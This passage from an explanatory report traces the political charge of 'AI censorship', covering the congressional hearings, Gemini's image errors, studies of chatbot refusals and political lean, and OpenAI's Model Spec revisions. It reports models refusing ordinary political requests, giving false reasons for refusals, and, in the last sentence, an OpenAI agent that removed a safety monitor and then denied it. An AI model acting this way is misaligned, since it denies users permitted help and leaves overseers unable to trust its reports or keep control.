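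David Sacks, an investor, podcaster and associate of Musk, drew the comparison with social media more sharply. Early in 2023 he said there was mounting evidence of bias in OpenAI's "safety layer", according to *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On 'Woke' ChatGPT*. He said anyone who had disliked Twitter's trust and safety team under the company's former managers should "wait until the AI does it". Sacks was treating a model's safety training as an automated version of the work done by trust and safety teams, the staff who write and enforce a platform's content rules.

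### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, turned this comparison into a theory in June 2023. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) considered five risks that people commonly attribute to AI and rejected four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or make inequality much worse.

Andreessen made the censorship charge while discussing the second risk, that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He had watched the same argument over social media, where governments and activists had been pressing for years over platforms' rules. He conceded that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, which nearly everyone would ban. But he argued that once a company has a system for restricting such content, people will keep demanding that it restrict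 more, and he called this slippery slope inevitable. He thought the pressure was now moving to AI under the name "alignment", and he asked whose values AI would be aligned with. Because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", from schools to loan applications, he argued that this fight mattered far more than the one over social media. He ended the passage by urging readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI".

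The slide towards more restrictions was not inevitable at AI Dungeon, where players' protests made the company retreat. But Andreessen was right that companies face more pressure to add restrictions than to remove them, at least until somebody organises opposition to the restrictions, and his essay helped to do that.

The problem for the technical field was that Andreessen, an influential investor, was telling a large audience that "alignment" meant controlling what AI may say, which is close to the misreading Christiano had warned of. But Andreessen rejected the risk of extinction because he saw AI as software that people own and control, with no life or wishes of its own. He would presumably have said so even if ChatGPT had never refused anyone. The essay therefore shows the confusion Christiano predicted, but it is poor evidence that this confusion led anyone to oppose work on catastrophic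 risk.

Andreessen accepted the fifth risk, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments "do bad things", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reprinted. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, without limiting the technology itself.

### The House hearing of February 2024

Jordan's subcommittee took up AI on February 6, 2024, when it published a report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. The report accused the NSF of paying for AI tools to censor speech "at scale" and of trying to hide this.

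The money came from a grant programme called Track F. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter who had covered the programme, told the subcommittee's hearing that day that twelve projects had received $750,000 each and that six of them had gone on to receive up to $5 million more. That makes a total of up to $39 million. One project was WiseDex, a University of Michigan tool to help platforms spot misinformation. In notes for a pitch to the agency, the team offered its service to companies that wanted to hand over "the difficult responsibility of censorship". Researchers at MIT had described military families, rural communities and older people as especially susceptible to misinformation.

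The Michigan notes helped the subcommittee because the applicants had chosen the word themselves. But a grant for a tool that finds false claims doesn't prove that anyone used the tool to remove a post. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed Lee Fang, an independent journalist and a witness for Issa's own side, on this point. Fang would say only that "the potential is there" and that evidence of such use would raise alarm. Issa answered that there clearly was some evidence.

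The grants in the NSF report were for software that reads what people write on social media. They had nothing to do with the complaint about ChatGPT, which was that it refuses to write some things. Both are called "AI censorship", and speakers at the hearing moved between them without noting the difference. The House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024) records Jordan's opening list, which began "First, it was Twitter" and went on to Facebook, YouTube, Amazon and then AI.

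Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group known for defending students and professors, raised the subject of chatbots. He called himself more left-wing and wished that "people on my political side of the fence" would take the bias in AI seriously. Among threats from government, he most feared overreaching regulation, because it could let a few people decide for everyone which ideas and questions to permit, in the name of "safety or alignment". As an example of the bias, he said that FIRE had asked ChatGPT to write a poem on why each member of the committee was the best politician in the country, and that it had refused only for Republicans, including Jordan and Dan Bishop of North Carolina.

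Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, replied with poems her staff had got from ChatGPT with the same kind of request. They praised Plaskett and eleven Republicans, including Jordan and Bishop. She tried to read the one about Jordan aloud, and he told her to put it in the record. Neither side said how many times it had tried. Both results may be genuine, since refusals vary between attempts and the two sides may have used different versions of ChatGPT. Together they show that the refusals FIRE got didn't come from a fixed rule against praising Republicans, but not whether ChatGPT refused Republicans more often, which would have taken many attempts for each name to establish.

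Fang had written about the suppression of both pro-Palestinian activists and opponents of vaccine mandates. He warned that "cheerleaders" for unaccountable moderation might become its next victims. Most Democrats on the panel didn't address this and instead discussed what Trump might do in a second term. Their witness, the former ambassador Norman Eisen, defended the government's right to tell AI companies its views on safety. This left the subject largely to Republicans, even though two of the witnesses they had called were not conservatives.

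Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, extended the charge to the government's work on severe risks. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Massie told the hearing that officials were "literally trying to ban math and powerful computers". The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results, but it banned neither math nor powerful computers. When Massie invited Lukianoff to agree with him, Lukianoff said that parts of the order were good but that he objected to its assumption that someone should regulate hate speech.

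The subcommittee subpoenaed the NSF the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). Conservative outlets such as Townhall (2024) presented what the report found as the work of the "censorship industrial complex". Three Democrats on the House science committee responded the next day in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), a statement from Valerie Foushee's office. They called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and said that the researchers it named, some of them students, had received death threats.

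Republicans had not yet united behind the charge. A science subcommittee held its own hearing on AI that same Tuesday, with an NSF official as a witness. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, complained that only one of the Republicans there had asked her about censorship.

### Gemini's pictures

Two weeks later, Google's chatbot Gemini produced a much better example than any poem. It had been able to make pictures of people since the start of February 2024. Around February 20, users began posting pictures it had made when asked for historical figures, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943, American founders who weren't white, and a female pope. Some users who asked for white people got a refusal and a short lecture. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on February 22.

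Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day in a company blog post that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may want more than one ethnicity. But the company had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting, and this produced the images of soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and wrongly treated some harmless requests as sensitive, which led to the refusals.

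The tuning addressed a real defect. Image models learn from pictures on the internet, and without correction they tend to draw chief executives as white men and cleaners as women. OpenAI had announced a similar correction to its own image generator, DALL-E 2, in July 2022. Users soon suspected that it worked by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to their requests, and many later suspected the same of Gemini. Google did not publish the details. If they were right, the problem came from instructions added to users' requests, which the model followed.

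Andreessen later said AI censorship was "100 percent intentional" and cited Gemini's Black George Washington as the result. He was right about the aim, since Google had deliberately tried to make Gemini's pictures diverse. But it is hard to believe that anyone at the company wanted racially diverse Nazis. Those pictures offended nearly everybody, including people who thought they made light of Nazi racism. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable".

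The episode mattered to the censorship charge because people could see the fault at a glance, without having to trust a screenshot of a refusal or compare two poems. The company also admitted the fault, which came from a deliberate attempt to make the product less offensive.

### The platform and "Censorship's Next Frontier"

The Republican Party devoted two sentences of its July 2024 platform to AI. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI built on free speech instead. Biden's order had sections on discrimination and civil rights, as well as on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the testing of powerful models. The party promised to repeal the whole order but did not say whether it objected to the tests.

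A Senate Commerce Committee document made the link to regulation explicit. It accused the federal cybersecurity agency CISA of becoming a social media censor and warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were now turning to AI. It advised members of Congress to remember CISA when they considered new AI rules or a new AI agency.

Jordan's subcommittee set out the full case in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report published on December 18, 2024. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, quotes the report's main claims in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026) to support a bill that would let people sue officials who use AI to violate their speech rights. The subcommittee claimed that the Biden administration had "regulated new AI models directly and indirectly" and had pressed companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic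 discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". It said the companies had "raced to comply" and had let the government inspect models before release.

The subcommittee's evidence about AI is mostly the administration's public requests. It shows that officials wanted less biased models and that companies said they would cooperate. From this, the subcommittee inferred that the government was using AI companies to suppress speech. For social media, it had emails in which a company wondered what officials wanted removed. The passages that Hageman quotes include nothing comparable, such as an official telling a company that its model should avoid a politician or refuse to make an argument.

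The dates also weaken the inference. ChatGPT was already refusing National Review's prompts in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order, and fear of another Tay is enough to explain those refusals. A defender of the report could answer that companies adjust early to rules they expect. That may be true of what they did in 2024, but someone would still have to show which refusals changed.

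The subcommittee also didn't separate rules about content from work on severe risks. It counted the inspection of new models as part of the censorship. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body, early access to their models. The institute's first published results on an Anthropic model, that November, covered areas such as biology and hacking skills. Those tests have nothing to do with how a chatbot describes Trump. One can reasonably fear that a government which sees every model before release will later gain influence over what the models say, and Lukianoff's warning about regulation is similar. The report also left out Plaskett's poems, which were in the subcommittee's record.

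Because it treated the two as one, it recommended that Congress keep the government out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias, and avoid needless regulation of AI in general, on the grounds that any regulation gives officials leverage. Here the censorship charge does become an argument against laws that don't limit what a chatbot may say. It is harder to tell whether that argument persuaded anyone who didn't already oppose such laws.

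A House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, offered Republicans a different view that same week. Its 253-page report, released on December 17, made 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The ACLU, the country's best-known civil liberties group, welcomed the report's attention to discrimination by AI systems, particularly facial recognition used by the police, and noted that the report urged narrow laws against concrete harms. The group was therefore asking for some of the protections against bias that Jordan's subcommittee had called censorship.

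Andreessen's position, meanwhile, had hardened. In an interview with journalist Bari Weiss that December, he said AI companies had been building "a censorship machine" from the start and had hired many of the people who used to moderate social media. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative advocacy group, reported that he considered political control of AI a thousand times more dangerous than control of social media, "maybe a million times". He hoped the incoming administration would expose it all. Sacks, whom Trump had just picked to run the White House's AI policy, shared the clip with the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again".

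## Do AI models suppress political views?

The censorship charge combines two claims: that chatbots refuse to discuss or express certain political views, and that the answers they do give favour one side. The poems that FIRE and Stacey Plaskett's staff got from ChatGPT did not settle either claim, but since 2025 researchers have tested both with thousands of requests at a time.

Leading American models refuse few requests on political subjects, though some will criticise one country's leader and not another's. When researchers make them choose a side on American policy questions, the models mostly choose the Democratic one.

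### How often models refuse

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that gives models the same material every two weeks. They took 421 topics, mostly from the research list of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. They told each model "repeat after me" and pasted in a page. The text is fairly neutral and the model only has to copy it, so a refusal is hard to justify.

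In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the pages and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The figure for GPT-4.1 probably overstates political refusals, because in about 70% of them the stated reason was the length of the text. That reason isn't reliable, however. GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, although it had copied longer text in more than 380 cases. The category it refused most was US political figures, with Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but this may only reflect the length of presidents' pages.

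Repeating the test also revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-5 had refused none of the ten or so pages on abortion, but in early September 2025 it began refusing two, and said that one contained "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1 soon refused three of them. To check that this wasn't chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and dodged the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had copied that page before.

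Texas legislators were passing a bill that week to let people sue distributors of abortion pills. The refusals look a little like a case Wang and Göksel had imagined, in which a chatbot refused to help with abortion because of the law. The researchers say they can only speculate about a connection with the bill, and a stricter rule on medical instructions could also have caused the refusals. The refusals also covered pages about both sides of the dispute.

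Noels and colleagues asked chatbots to "Tell me about" named political figures, which is closer to ordinary use than asking them to copy a page. They counted 3.3% of the 156,486 answers they collected, from models released in 2024 or earlier, as refusals. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Among Western models, Gemini with its default safety filters refused most, especially about people from the United States and other rich countries. Because much of the refusing came from filters, we can infer little from it about how Google had trained the model.

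People also ask chatbots to argue for a position. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested this in a 2025 study for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. They took 50 headlines from 30 American news sources, from the New York Times to Infowars, and had AI models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models (GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side.

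None of the four models refused any of the 4,224 requests, but some of their posts argued the opposite of what the researchers had asked for. When asked to argue for "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each argued for "yes" 22% of the time. When asked to argue for "yes", GPT-4o argued for "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. Gemini reversed the requested position in only 2–3% of its posts.

Some of these reversals are probably classification errors. GPT-4o classified which side each post took, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Such errors can't explain the difference between models, since GPT-4o also classified Gemini's posts and found few reversals. The instructions were also confusing, because the model had to collect the arguments for answering no and then write a post that didn't mention the question. A model could confuse the two sides and argue for the conventional opinion instead.

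The reversed posts fit that explanation better than a partisan one. GPT-4o defended free speech in four of the five cases where it was supposed to argue against it. When asked for a post saying Elon Musk should suffer for funding Democrats, it defended his right to fund any party. DeepSeek was supposed to argue that event organisers need not always put safety first, but it wrote that they must. Still, a user who wanted an unpopular argument would have received a popular one without being told.

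### Chinese models and the state

DeepSeek's overall refusal rate is close to those of the American models, but it refuses different subjects. Dai and colleagues included 20 topics known to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on these topics, at nearly the same rate in English as in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

DeepSeek also refused much more consistently. GPT-4.1 refused 5.55% of all pages on some dates but copied the same pages on others, compared with 0.22% for DeepSeek in English and 0.10% in Chinese. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were error codes with the words "Content Exists Risk". Its consistency and these error codes both suggest a filter.

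DeepSeek's models can favour the Chinese government even without the extra filters. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, other companies can run them, and Meta's Oversight Board tested two on Google's servers with those filters switched off. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer to all 60 questions about whether China's leaders and institutions did a good job and deserved support or protest. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of the answers it gave about China and 2% of those about Turkey. DeepSeek appears to have trained some of this bias into the models, or they learned it from their training text, so users abroad get it too.

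Chinese models also differ in how they handle the subject. Noels and colleagues found that Baidu's model rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted information. That finding is weak because the other models agreed on a crime or misdeed for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born people in the test.

Because these refusals stem from Chinese regulations, they are censorship even under the narrowest definition. No American law requires a company to protect a politician from criticism, but an American company's filter can still block some of the same history because it involves violence. OpenAI's filter for developers flagged the Chinese topics more than any others, usually for that reason. Violence accounted for 81.5% of all its flags, including one on a passage about the car crash that killed Biden's first wife and daughter.

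### Flyers against kings and presidents

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) documents a more awkward problem that American models have with foreign governments. The Board is a group of outside experts that rules on how Meta moderates its social networks, and Meta pays for it through an independent trust.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven English prompts about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish people for insulting their rulers or government, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States don't. The Board sent each request five times from an internet address in Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, and got 13,524 usable replies.

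Two of the prompts asked for criticism, one in a protest flyer and the other in a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were almost nine times higher for a restrictive place. That estimate is rough because the sample included only ten places, and anything from about three to 27 times would fit the data.

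Refusal rates varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the permissive places and 30% for the restrictive ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (version 4.5) refused 16% and 59%, respectively. The Board's text and one of its tables give conflicting rates for several Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models, so those rates are omitted here.

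Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. In one refusal, about Turkey's president, it claimed that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The flyers against Trump and King Charles show that it either had no such rule or didn't follow it. The Board points out that such plausible-sounding reasons may mislead users.

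The Oversight Board says it cannot tell what caused the pattern, but the results for Taiwan suggest a possible cause. Taiwan has free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. This gap would fit a model that had learned to be cautious about anything related to China, rather than one that had only learned which countries jail critics.

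The models may also have absorbed state censorship from their training text. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in Nature that May, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, so a state that controls what people publish in its language can apparently influence a foreign model without intending to.

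A more sympathetic explanation is concern for the user. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for restrictive places and 12% for permissive ones. The Board objects that a protester in Brisbane, where criticising the Saudi government is legal, might not get help with a flyer. But its prompt began "There is a protest in" and then named the country concerned, so a model could reasonably take the user to be in Thailand, where such a flyer can put its author in prison. Someone planning that protest presumably knows the law already, and a warning with the flyer would have served them better than a refusal. Repeating the experiment with the protest in Australia would test the Board's objection properly.

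The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions on the same leaders and institutions. They declined 41% of these requests, and the rate was the same for both groups of places. Refusals depended more on which company made the model than on which government the question was about. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash declined most often, while Grok, Llama and the DeepSeek models almost always answered.

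These results do not fit well with the American version of the charge, in which companies suppress conservatives. Calvert (2026) draws this contrast in *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The Federal Trade Commission was then consulting on a policy against companies that secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons. Calvert calls the premise that companies do this speculative and describes the Board's finding as a "different yet real problem".

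### What a few prompts can show

Advocates on every side also publish their own tests, which are usually much smaller. FIRE's test using poems and National Review's evening of testing ChatGPT are typical. The Future of Free Speech ran a similar test before it commissioned Greene and Shapiro, and reported that chatbots would not write a Facebook post against transgender women competing in women's sport. Such tests can show that a model sometimes refuses a request that a great many people consider legitimate, which gives the company something useful to investigate.

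A screenshot of a chatbot praising one party's politician and refusing to praise the other's can't establish that the model treats one party worse. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of requests for a poem praising a politician, whatever the party. Someone who asks once for a Democrat and once for a Republican has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of getting only the Democratic poem. If a hundred people try it, about 24 will have a screenshot that seems to show bias against Republicans. About 24 others will have the opposite screenshot, but they are less likely to be looking for evidence of bias.

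More attempts make bias easier to detect, and smaller differences require more of them. Claude Sonnet 4's five refusals for Xi and none for Trump would be very unlikely if it refused both at the same rate. A subtler bias, such as refusing 50% of requests for one party and 40% for the other, would take nearly 400 attempts per party to detect reliably. A small test with no refusals is also weak evidence, because a model that grants five requests out of five might still refuse 45% of the time.

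The choice of prompts can also skew the results. An advocate who tries thirty prompts and publishes the worst five has shown only how the model responds to those five. Greene and Shapiro avoided this problem by drawing headlines at random, and the Board avoided it by using the same wording for every leader. But none of the four large studies put matched requests about Democrats and Republicans to current models hundreds of times, which is the test needed to check National Review's complaint. A model could still refuse requests about one side slightly more often.

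### How researchers measure slant

Measuring political slant requires deciding where the middle is. Most early studies gave models questionnaires designed for people, such as the Political Compass, an online test with statements like "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reviews these studies. They mostly agree that chatbots lean left, but even reversing the order of "agree or disagree" can change the chatbots' answers.

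A better method compares models with real people on the same questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this in three ways for 43 models:

- As members of Congress. The models voted on 1,221 bills from 2007 onwards. A standard statistical method then placed them on a map with 1,327 real legislators, where those who often vote alike sit close together. On the main party dimension most models fell between the two parties. On a second dimension, usually taken to reflect civil rights, they were on the liberal side of the typical Democrat.
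- As Supreme Court justices. The models ruled on 1,749 cases. All of those that the researchers could place came out to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts, a moderate conservative.
- As voters. The models answered 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. On a scale where strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about –3, every model scored below zero. The most conservative were close to people who call themselves weak Democrats, and the most liberal were well to the left of strong Democrats.

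The three tests rank the models in different orders. GLM 5 Turbo, from a Chinese company, was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. A vote in Congress depends on party tactics and on details that a short description leaves out, and many Supreme Court cases end unanimously. The voter test uses direct questions about policies, so it is the most relevant to the complaint that chatbots have political opinions.

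That test is artificial too, since the prompt begins "Pretend you are a U.S. voter" and allows only a one-word answer. The researchers tried other wordings, including one that didn't ask the model to pretend, and the answers mostly stayed the same. When they asked the models to answer "as an LLM", several declined to take a position. A chatbot that leans left when forced to choose may therefore show much less of that leaning to a user who asks about gun control.

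Political positions also varied by model and issue. In roughly half of the model-issue combinations, the model was to the left of the average strong Democrat, and in about 3% it was to the right of the average strong Republican. The leftward lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters. Individual models could also be mixed. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

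A third method is to ask ordinary people how slanted an answer seems. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used it in a Stanford working paper of May 2025. According to The Future of Free Speech, people in such assessments rated answers from Grok 3, the chatbot Musk promoted as the alternative to "woke AI", as slanting strongly to the left. In the voter test, Grok models were also on the Democratic side, though they were the most conservative on average. User ratings have the advantage of measuring what people notice in a normal answer. But an accurate answer will seem slanted to someone who holds a mistaken belief, so a company can't tell from the ratings whether the answer is slanted or the reader is mistaken.

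It isn't clear that the slant changes anyone's mind. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model, and on average the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position. The shift came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. When the model had no such instructions, they detected no effect and could rule out one as large as the threshold they had set in advance. The experiment didn't test the effect of years of daily use.

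### Where the slant comes from

Critics are wrong to blame safety training for a model's political lean if the lean comes from the training text. They have a better case if it comes from fine-tuning and human ratings, although models learn much besides safety at that stage.

Aldahoul and colleagues used the voter questions to compare three models before and after this later training. Before it, the Falcon and Qwen models were near the political centre, and Meta's Llama was near it in one of two survey years. Afterwards, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen moved the most, by 3.4 points on the 2022 scale, and Llama the least, by 1.0. The researchers conclude that the later training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

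A base model's politics are hard to measure with a questionnaire, because the model isn't trained to answer questions and an erratic mixture of liberal and conservative answers averages out near the centre even if the model has no moderate tendency. Before tuning, these models gave a nearly even mixture and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Their answers weren't random, since they mostly stayed the same when the options were reordered, but a fourth model chose the first option every time and the team had to drop it. Tuning may partly have brought out a lean that the questionnaire couldn't detect in a base model.

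Instead of using questionnaires, Lerner and Yvon measure how well a model predicts political texts, which works the same way before and after tuning. A model gives every possible next word a probability. The lower the probability of the word that actually follows, the greater the "surprise", which is measured in bits as minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of ten. Dividing the total for a text by its length gives a score that can be compared between parties.

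They applied this to manifestos and parliamentary speeches in a total of 37 languages, using five pairs of base and tuned models. In one test, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how well the model predicted their texts, giving 0 points to the worst predicted and 4 to the best. A model that treated the families evenly would give each an average of 2. Social democrats got 3.0 to 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties got 0.4 to 0.8. Tuning barely changed these scores. In a separate set of speeches from the European Parliament, the scores before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

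From this they infer that political unfairness comes from the original text and that tuning hardly affects it. That holds for their measure, which also predicts how well a model translates each party's speeches. But the models seem to favor large, established parties rather than simply the left. Mainstream conservatives scored 2.4 to 3.1, above the even mark and above most of the scores for parties to the left of the social democrats.

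The two studies can both be right. Nationalist prose may be unfamiliar to a model because its initial training text contained little of it, and tuning on other subjects will not fix that. But a modest number of example answers can change which side the model takes when asked about healthcare. So the initial text probably determines which views a model can express fluently, while later training has more influence on which views it presents as its own. Neither study separates the safety part of that later training from the rest. Raters who prefer thoughtful, educated-sounding answers might push a model leftwards even without any rules about offensive content.

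### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models' leftward lean is unavoidable and that calling it a bias is a mistake. The argument relies on two of the three aims developers commonly have for their models, which are to be harmless, helpful and honest.

On harmlessness, Hagendorff cites moral psychology research which finds that people on the left care most about fairness and avoiding harm, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Companies' guidelines cover harm and fairness but don't tell a model to honour authority or tradition. An honest model will also follow the scientific consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, and people on the far right reject that consensus more often. A model that gave both sides equal weight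 would look neutral but mislead its users. Hagendorff therefore believes that researchers who call for political neutrality are arguing against alignment itself.

The point about honesty is sound for factual questions. A company shouldn't "balance" a chatbot's answer that human activity is warming the climate to please anyone. But most of the questions on which models lean left aren't factual. Whether the government should spend more on welfare, for example, depends partly on what a person values. Experts also don't always side with the left. Most economists think rent control reduces the supply of housing, and an honest answer should include that too.

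The premise about harm is weaker. Conservatives also care about harm, but they often differ from liberals on who suffers it. An opponent of abortion thinks it kills a child, and someone who wants more police is worried about the victims of crime. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't specify which of these harms count. The people who write the guidelines or rate the answers decide that, and models from different companies differ. Of the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared issue by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion, though Anthropic helped popularise the "harmless, helpful and honest" formula.

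Hagendorff supports the moral claim with studies that associate left-led governments with less inequality, better health and fewer wars, and left-leaning people with more open and reflective thinking. These findings are mostly correlations, and they concern the merits of the left rather than whether a chatbot must agree with the left to be harmless. Hagendorff also concedes that many studies of political bias in models use poor methods, but argues that a left lean must exist because so many of them report one. Studies that share a flaw could all be wrong in the same direction. The comparison with voters is better evidence for the lean than the number of questionnaires.

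Even if both premises are true, they don't justify the word "must". A model can avoid harm and tell the truth without taking a side on disputed policy, as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually did when the Oversight Board asked for opinions. Hagendorff allows for this in places, accepting that developers might approximate neutrality.

The argument would also hurt the people it defends. If aligning a model really meant making it left-wing, conservatives would have good reason to oppose alignment, including the research meant to keep powerful systems under control. The measurements support a narrower complaint, about guidelines and ratings that a company can change.

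## What have AI companies changed in response?

Since early 2025, the large American AI companies have rewritten those guidelines and changed how they train models to refuse requests. They now want their models to discuss almost any political subject, and some publish scores for political bias. OpenAI, which has published the most detail, kept its rules on weapons and other severe harms. Political pressure probably affected the timing and wording of these changes. But users had complained about refusals since 2023, and researchers had technical reasons to replace the old training method.

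### OpenAI's rules on contested subjects

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which first appeared in May 2024. It trains its models to follow the Spec but admits that they don't yet do so fully. On February 12, 2025, three weeks after Trump's second inauguration, it released a new version that had grown from 10 pages to 63, according to ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies*.

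OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore and debate any idea with a chatbot unless doing so would cause significant harm. OpenAI still forbade chatbots from giving detailed instructions for building a bomb.

The new version also described refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda. OpenAI was conceding one of its critics' main points, that declining to answer can favour one side. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* called this a major shift, saying that OpenAI's models had previously avoided controversial topics outright. That is an exaggeration, since ChatGPT had already answered plenty of political questions, including some of National Review's in 2023.

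The force of each rule depends on its rank. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority, three of which matter most here:

- Root rules, which no user or developer can switch off. They are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to a catastrophe or causing direct physical harm.
- User-level defaults, which apply until a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. The rule that the model should answer from an objective point of view is one of these.
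- Guidelines, which context alone can override. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline.

A school that builds a homework helper on OpenAI's model can therefore have it avoid the topic of abortion without breaking the Spec. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.

OpenAI distinguishes between a model giving an opinion on a contested question and helping a user argue for one. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side, though it should say that slavery is wrong if asked whether slavery should be legal. It should generally write a one-sided argument for anyone who requests one, even one that Stalin was a good leader. A developer can also make the model argue against affirmative action by default, and OpenAI concedes that users may not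 know this.

Two of the sample answers suggest that OpenAI had followed the public complaints closely. In one, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, and OpenAI wants the model to say yes. The question closely resembles one that conservatives shared in 2023, about using a racial slur to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. In the other, a user asks about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI treats refusing to answer as a violation, and it treats describing the square's monuments without mentioning the massacre the same way. Noels and colleagues would call the second response soft censorship.

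OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This concern is more about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, than about refusals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier OpenAI had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

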